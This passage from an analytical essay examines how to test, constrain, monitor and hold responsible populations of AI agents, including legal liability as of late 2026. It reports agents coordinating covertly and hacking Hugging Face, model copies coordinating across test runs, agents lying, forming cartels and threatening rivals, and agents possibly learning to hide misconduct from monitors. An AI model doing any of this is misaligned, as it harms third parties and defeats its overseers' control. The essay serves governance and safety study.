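Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents together, including in long simulations without a fixed script, and checking how well the results match real use. Some collective biases appear only above a certain group size, so testers would need to try several sizes. Developers had done little of this by August 2026. Anderson found only two examples in the reports developers publish with new models: some basic tests of group abilities for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

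A group of agents may do better than one agent just because it uses more computing power. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, therefore propose dividing the group's performance by the best a single agent can do with the same total budget. Suppose 20 agents find 60 security flaws, while one agent finds 30 with its usual budget and 50 with 20 times as much. The group's advantage is then 60/50, or 1.2, rather than 60/30, or 2. This ratio helps show whether working together adds anything. It is less useful for measuring danger, because attackers could do the same damage with 60 flaws however the agents found them. A high ratio also doesn't show that the group has a goal.

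Whole-population testing assumes that we can learn something about a hundred thousand agents by testing a hundred. If behaviour changes abruptly at some size in between, the test will miss it. Large tests are also risky, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Testers can reduce the risk by isolating the population more strictly, but this makes the test less realistic.

### Limiting what each agent can do

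In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building large systems from deliberately limited agents. For example, no single agent in a company should be able to read private data, browse untrusted web pages and also write freely to outsiders. Designers would also specify what each agent may pass on to the others, and the two office agents had no such rules.

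Designers have to choose limits that matter for the particular agent. A chess program that looks up stored positions plays better with more memory but not with more time per move, while the reverse is true of a program that calculates ahead. The coordinator needs limits too, because one that has access to everything and can do anything would be the powerful single agent the designers wanted to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates, or using several coordinators that check each other.

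They accept that such a system will have less general ability for the same amount of computing, and do not claim it is always the better choice. A more serious difficulty is that designers have to foresee how limited abilities might combine. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind worry about this in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of narrower agents. In their example, one agent finds company reports, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a coordinator writes the summary, so the group can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone.

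### Rules for the place where agents meet

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and outside regulation. Agents would deal with each other in a "sandbox economy", which *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) defines as a set of linked digital markets where agents trade. Designers would control how much passes between the sandbox and the human economy.

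Some of these measures suit harms that are by-products of what agents do. Agents that fill a shared database with near-copies of existing entries make it harder for everyone else to search, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging more for such entries. The higher fee will probably reduce accidental clutter, but a group that wants to make the database unusable might just pay it. Against such groups, the proposal relies on automatic brakes that slow or halt the whole market, and on ways to stop an agent together with any work it has handed to others.

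The four layers protect each other only if they tend to fail for different reasons, which is doubtful if one model runs both the traders and their overseers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other problems. A completely sealed market has little economic value, and any opening is a possible leak. Human checkers may not keep up. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones, and whoever controls the central machinery could abuse it. Market rules also apply only to agents that stay in the market, whereas OpenAI's agents met on a server nobody had intended as a meeting place.

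Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, use a hundred fishing boats to illustrate the problem of careless competitors. After a radio warning about whales, 90 boats turn back and the other ten return with a full catch. Next time, fewer captains may turn back. Making the 90 more conscientious would not help, so Bariach and Law want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

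A fine is one such condition. If a boat earns $1,000 by ignoring the warning and the harbourmaster catches one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $5,000 to make turning back more profitable. It also has to reach the offender, and an AI agent might escape it by reappearing under a new name. This is one reason Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a permanent identity tied to its legal owner.

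Somebody also has to oversee agents that belong to different companies. Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the naming-game experiments, argues in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) that a few platforms will probably govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide these powers among different institutions, as markets do. The July incident had a different problem. OpenAI owned all the agents and could have stopped them at any time, but it did not know what they were doing.

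### Robots that are meant to swarm

Designers of robot swarms rely on unplanned group behaviour, which most engineers treat as a fault, to get useful behaviour from simple robots that respond to their neighbours and surroundings. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, propose assessing the risks separately for the individual robot and for the swarm. For example, a single robot may be too light to damage a footbridge that 40 of them would break. Seven of the ten safety questions they adopt from Hunt and Hauert concern the swarm as a whole, including one about whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behaviour.

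That question matters because an operator can't rely on stopping a swarm by removing a few members. No robot has a fixed role, so the others carry on when some break down, which is also the main attraction of a swarm.

Before anyone builds a swarm, Winfield and colleagues would also present the idea to residents, regulators and others it might affect, and let them reject it. Developers of AI agents could do the same when they intend agents to organise themselves. But the method depends on people imagining what might go wrong, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that it won't reveal every risk. It is easier to imagine what might go wrong with robots that only sense what is near them than with language models that can turn a file server into a message board. The method also has little track record, since Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial robot swarms when they wrote.

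### What managing a lake can teach

Hyland and colleagues remark that people have long experience of regulating markets and ecosystems. The manager of a cloudy lake can't control the water fleas directly, so she changes a condition, such as the amount of fertiliser running in or the number of bream, and watches how the lake responds before deciding what to do next. An operator can treat a population of agents the same way, even without knowing whether the population has a goal.

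Lakes also show that removing a cause may not remove its effect. A lake that fertiliser has turned cloudy can stay cloudy after farms use less of it. Deleting the note that started a bad habit may also achieve nothing once agents have begun to repeat the habit to each other. A short, strong push sometimes works better than gentle pressure, as when managers remove most of a lake's bream at once. Adding a few agents temporarily could similarly shift a population that is stuck with an opinion its members disfavour.

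Unlike a lake, agents may read about a new limit and change their behaviour before it takes effect. Lakes also respond slowly enough to give people time to think, but agents may not. OpenAI's agents shared working Hugging Face passwords on July 10 and were running commands on the company's servers the next day, so an operator who waits to see what happens needs an automatic way to slow or stop the agents.

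In other ways the operator is better placed than a lake manager. She can copy a population, change one thing in one copy and compare the two, whereas the manager has only one lake. She can also retrain the agents or switch them all off. A manager who has to save the lake has no equivalent to switching it off, but the operator has no duty to keep the population running unless it or its agents have interests of their own.

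### What has changed since July 2026

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, then changed both the agents and the conditions they work under. In October, it announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the new setup, including ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate.

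It is also training models to recognise broken or impossible tasks and stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. This training fits the diagnosis that each copy had the same habits. If the population had a goal that its members did not share, retraining them one at a time might not correct it.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. It expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*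 argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

Other organisations have also begun to treat groups of agents as a separate problem. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published in July, includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. The problem is therefore not confined to OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

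Changing the members also has side effects. Anthropic trained some Claude models to run businesses and to resist hostile agents, and in Vending Bench Arena these models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Anderson expects the opposite danger when developers train agents to cooperate, because agents that readily accept tasks from each other are also easier to draw into something nobody authorised. He doubts that penalising bad behaviour whenever a monitor detects it will solve either problem, since agents that still benefit from it may learn to hide it.

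## Who is responsible for what a population of agents does

Correcting a population of agents doesn't settle who should answer for the harm it has already done. Philosophers and lawyers struggled with this question long before AI, because people in large organisations often together do harm that none of them would have done alone.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, each person's part may be too small to deserve much blame. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, gives the example of Britain's National Health Service, which treated thousands of patients with contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Doctors, managers and politicians all made mistakes, but many played a small part, worked under pressure or understood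 only some of what was happening. The blame they deserve may therefore add up to much less than the harm seems to call for.

A responsibility gap can arise even if nobody made a mistake. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines can't predict what the machines will do, and so can't fairly be blamed for it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, but agrees that such gaps are possible. He adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which a gap exists when something that can act but can't bear blame does harm, nobody else is fully responsible for the harm, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

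Suppose a care home, a software firm and a pharmacy each run an AI agent. The care home's agent sends the software firm's agent a resident's weight as 132, meaning pounds, but leaves out the unit. The software firm's agent has to order a drug at 10 milligrams per kilogram. It takes the weight to be 132 kilograms and orders 1,320 milligrams, although the resident weighs 60 kilograms and should get 600. The pharmacy's agent confirms that the dose matches the weight on the order and sends the drug, and the resident ends up in hospital.

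Each company can say its own part was small. The care home left out the unit, the software firm guessed it, and the pharmacy trusted a number it could have questioned. The care home normally uses a different software firm, whose agent expects pounds, but that service was down, so the care home's agent picked a replacement from an online market. Nobody knew that these three agents would ever work together, and nobody had tested them together, so there may also be a responsibility gap.

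If one company had run all three agents, whoever designed the pipeline should have tested it, but with three companies, nobody designed the whole pipeline. Each company has only its own logs and may refuse to share them, so the resident's family may never learn where the error began. If the agents run on a fourth company's model, that company may also be to blame, but it can reply that the other three should have given their agents clearer instructions.

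### List's case for holding non-human agents responsible

List thinks a non-human agent could sometimes itself be responsible for what it does. Economists explain what companies do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. AI systems can be agents under the same conditions that he and Pettit set for groups. He also suggests that a company is a kind of AI that runs on people instead of chips.

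He then argues that what such an agent does does not automatically count as something the people behind it did. People are responsible for a company's action only to the extent that they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. The same goes for the people who operate, own or build an AI system. Similarly, parents shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

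Even the combined responsibility of everyone involved may be too small for the harm done. List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet no one's legal responsibility seemed to match the disaster. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap.

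But a gap doesn't show that there is anything to fill it. If a hurricane destroys a town and no person is to blame, it does not follow that the hurricane is. List therefore sets three conditions for being fit to bear responsibility:

- *Moral agency*: it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- *Knowledge*: it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or can reasonably get it.
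- *Control*: it is able to choose between its options.

A well-organised company can meet these conditions, for example by having an ethics committee whose decisions the rest of the company follows. In 2021 List thought that AI systems were well short of moral agency, but he saw no reason in principle why later systems should also fall short. Some of OpenAI's agents have since come closer, such as those that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because they thought it unethical. But the population had no procedure for making their judgement binding on the other agents. So even if some of its members were moral agents, the population probably was not.

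List's practical proposals are tentative. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be responsible, or if a legal representative takes on full responsibility for it. The system or its representative might need assets or insurance to pay for any harm. Where we want to use a system that isn't fit, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays even if nobody was careless. The resident's family would then not have to prove negligence, but a court would still have to decide which of the three companies was operating the system that did the harm.

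List treats moral status as separate from responsibility. The law could let an AI system own property or make contracts if this served people, or other beings that matter in their own right. To matter in its own right, a system would need at least the potential for conscious experience, and he thinks that companies and the AI systems of 2021 had no such potential. A population could therefore be responsible for what it does even if it has no interests and nobody owes it anything.

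### Can a group be to blame if its members can't be?

The philosopher Dylan Brown holds that a group can't be morally responsible if none of its members are. He accepts that an AI system can be a member of an organisation if its role allows it to make decisions that count as the organisation's own. But he argues that a group of people and AI systems can have a moral property, such as blameworthiness, only if members who can have that property hold suitable roles and remain connected to what the group does. If he is right, a population made up entirely of agents that can't be blameworthy can't be blameworthy either.

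Storrs-Fox similarly thinks that a company understands moral matters through the people in it, and that it is culpable for an action only if it could have applied that understanding to the action. If a company's only human employee is an ethics officer who never sees what its AI purchasing agents are doing, the company probably isn't culpable for what they buy.

List considers the objection that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do. He answers that it matters only whether the company responds to them, not how. The human brain seems to support him, since a person can be to blame for something even though no single neuron can. Brown could reply that neurons, unlike members of an organisation, don't hold roles or make decisions.

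Their disagreement matters most for a population whose members can't make moral judgements but whose procedures can, for example by checking every plan against moral rules and blocking any that break them. If the members can make moral judgements, as some language models perhaps can, Brown's principle doesn't rule out blaming the group.

### Letting the builders off

In practice, blaming the population could also protect the people who built it or profit from it. In 2017 a European Parliament report proposed exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List replies that companies are legal persons too, and that this doesn't excuse their managers.

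His reply is right about blame, but making the population a separate legal person can still change who pays. Suppose a population earns its owner $5 million a year and has a one in ten chance each year of doing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so an owner who had to pay for all of it would make the population safer or switch it off. But if the population is a legal person with $20 million from its owner, and the owner risks nothing else, the owner's expected loss is only $2 million a year. Keeping the population running is then profitable, and the victims of an accident would be $80 million short. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 million would fix this, because the premium would have to cover the expected damage.

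Some philosophers think that when a group does harm, particular members are usually to blame. Someone who acts as part of a group can do more harm than someone acting alone, and so has a duty to take more care. By the same reasoning, a company that launches thousands of agents should check more than whether each one is safe.

### A company and a river

The law already treats some organizations as persons. A company can own property, make contracts, sue, and pay damages and fines. It usually also has to pay for harm its employees do in the course of their work.

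Companies have been harder to deal with under criminal law. The prosecution of the ferry's owner for manslaughter failed in 1990 because English law required proof that a senior manager was personally guilty. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a court can convict an organisation if the way it managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the failure, but none of them has to be personally guilty.

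New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with the river's Māori tribes, who regard it as an ancestor and had pursued claims over it for more than a century. The government provided a fund of NZ$30 million to support the river's health. Two guardians speak for the river, one nominated by the government and one by the tribes, so the arrangement doesn't require the river to have goals or make decisions of its own.

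| | Company | Whanganui River | Population of AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who speaks for it | Directors and managers | Two guardians | Nobody, unless its operators or a court appoint someone |
| What belongs to it | What its records and contracts specify | The river from the mountains to the sea | May change by the minute |
| Whose money is at stake | Its own | Its own, with support from a public fund | Its operators' |
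| Main purpose of legal status | To let people do business together | To protect the river | Still to decide |

To fit the company model, a population would need assets, a register of its members, and someone with authority to act for it. It would also have to respond to punishment. Fines work on companies because the people who run them want to keep the money. A fine on a population of agents would fall on whoever funds it, so a court could fine that person directly instead. The agents that did the harm may also have stopped running long before the case reaches court.

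The river model would require a population of agents to have guardians who know what is good for it. The river's guardians can look to its health and to what the tribes value in it, but it is doubtful that a population of agents has a good of its own. If it did, its guardians might have to oppose shutting it down, even when people's safety required it.

A guardian could be more useful if she worked for the public instead. In the care home's case, a guardian with access to all three companies' logs and the power to pause all three agents could find the missing unit in an afternoon and prevent a second overdose. But she would be a supervisor, and the law could appoint one without making the agents a legal person.

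A court could not use either model to determine which agents belong to the population. The care home's agent may deal with a hundred others in a day, and a different set the next. Only three of them contributed to the overdose. The court would have to identify those three before it could hold their population liable, and by then it would also know which companies ran them.

### What the law says in late 2026

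The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and deployers, who use AI systems in their work. In the example, the software firm is probably a provider and the care home a deployer, while the developer of the underlying model has duties of its own. These duties apply to particular systems and models, and the Act gives nobody the job of checking what several companies' agents do when they interact.

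The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, deals better with such chains. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, even if the manufacturers were careful. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, which matters if one has gone bankrupt. The care home made no product, so a claim against it would depend on ordinary negligence law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

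The United States has no general federal law that divides these duties, so victims rely mostly on each state's negligence, product liability and contract law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California law, in force since January, that stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The law suits chains of companies because it covers users as well as developers. But a defendant can still argue that another company was partly at fault, so the law wouldn't settle how the three companies share the cost.

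That law is now part of the first major lawsuit over the July incident. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29. The group alleges that the agents knowingly broke into Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop, and says that responding to the incident diverted the group's own work and resources. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

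Criminal charges look less likely. Under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that no person at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that if OpenAI's employees had done what its agents did, the published reports would read like a confession. But the agents were not employees, and Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). By mid-October, prosecutors had filed no charges, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986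 Law*).

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would change the hacking law, with separate tests for operators and developers of AI agents (葉, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 2026). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. It is much easier to prove that developers should have known than that they knew. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), so the bill may not pass.

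The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable models on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, notes how few people the Commission has to evaluate these models. The Commission can withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, but its first step was milder. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Commission's AI Office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information.

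Legal experts disagree on whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release, and most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the July incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

### Does the whole need to have a goal?

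People can be responsible for what a population of agents does whether or not the population has a goal of its own. A dam has no goals, but its owner is responsible if it bursts because nobody repaired it. The same is true for the owner of a tiger, which does have goals, if it escapes from an unlocked cage. Jack Nelson, a security executive, made the tiger comparison when Tucker asked him about the AI companies. Neither the three agents nor the companies behind them aimed at the overdose, but the companies should still compensate the resident.

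On List's view, a population can itself be responsible only if it is an agent, which requires goals, and can tell right from wrong and act accordingly. The congested queue has no goals, so it doesn't qualify. A honeybee swarm may have a goal, but it doesn't qualify either, because it can't tell right from wrong.

A population's goals can also affect how much blame its operator deserves, because they affect what she should have expected. If the harm was a by-product, removing one cause may be enough. But removing only one cause would be careless if she knew the agents had already found another way to produce the same outcome, whether because of a shared goal or a shared habit.

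The lawyer Elimu Kajunju similarly told Johnson that only the first AI company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know this was possible. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the warning signs weeks before the attack, so the company's responsibility depends much more on what it did with that knowledge than on whether the 1,200 agents had a collective goal.
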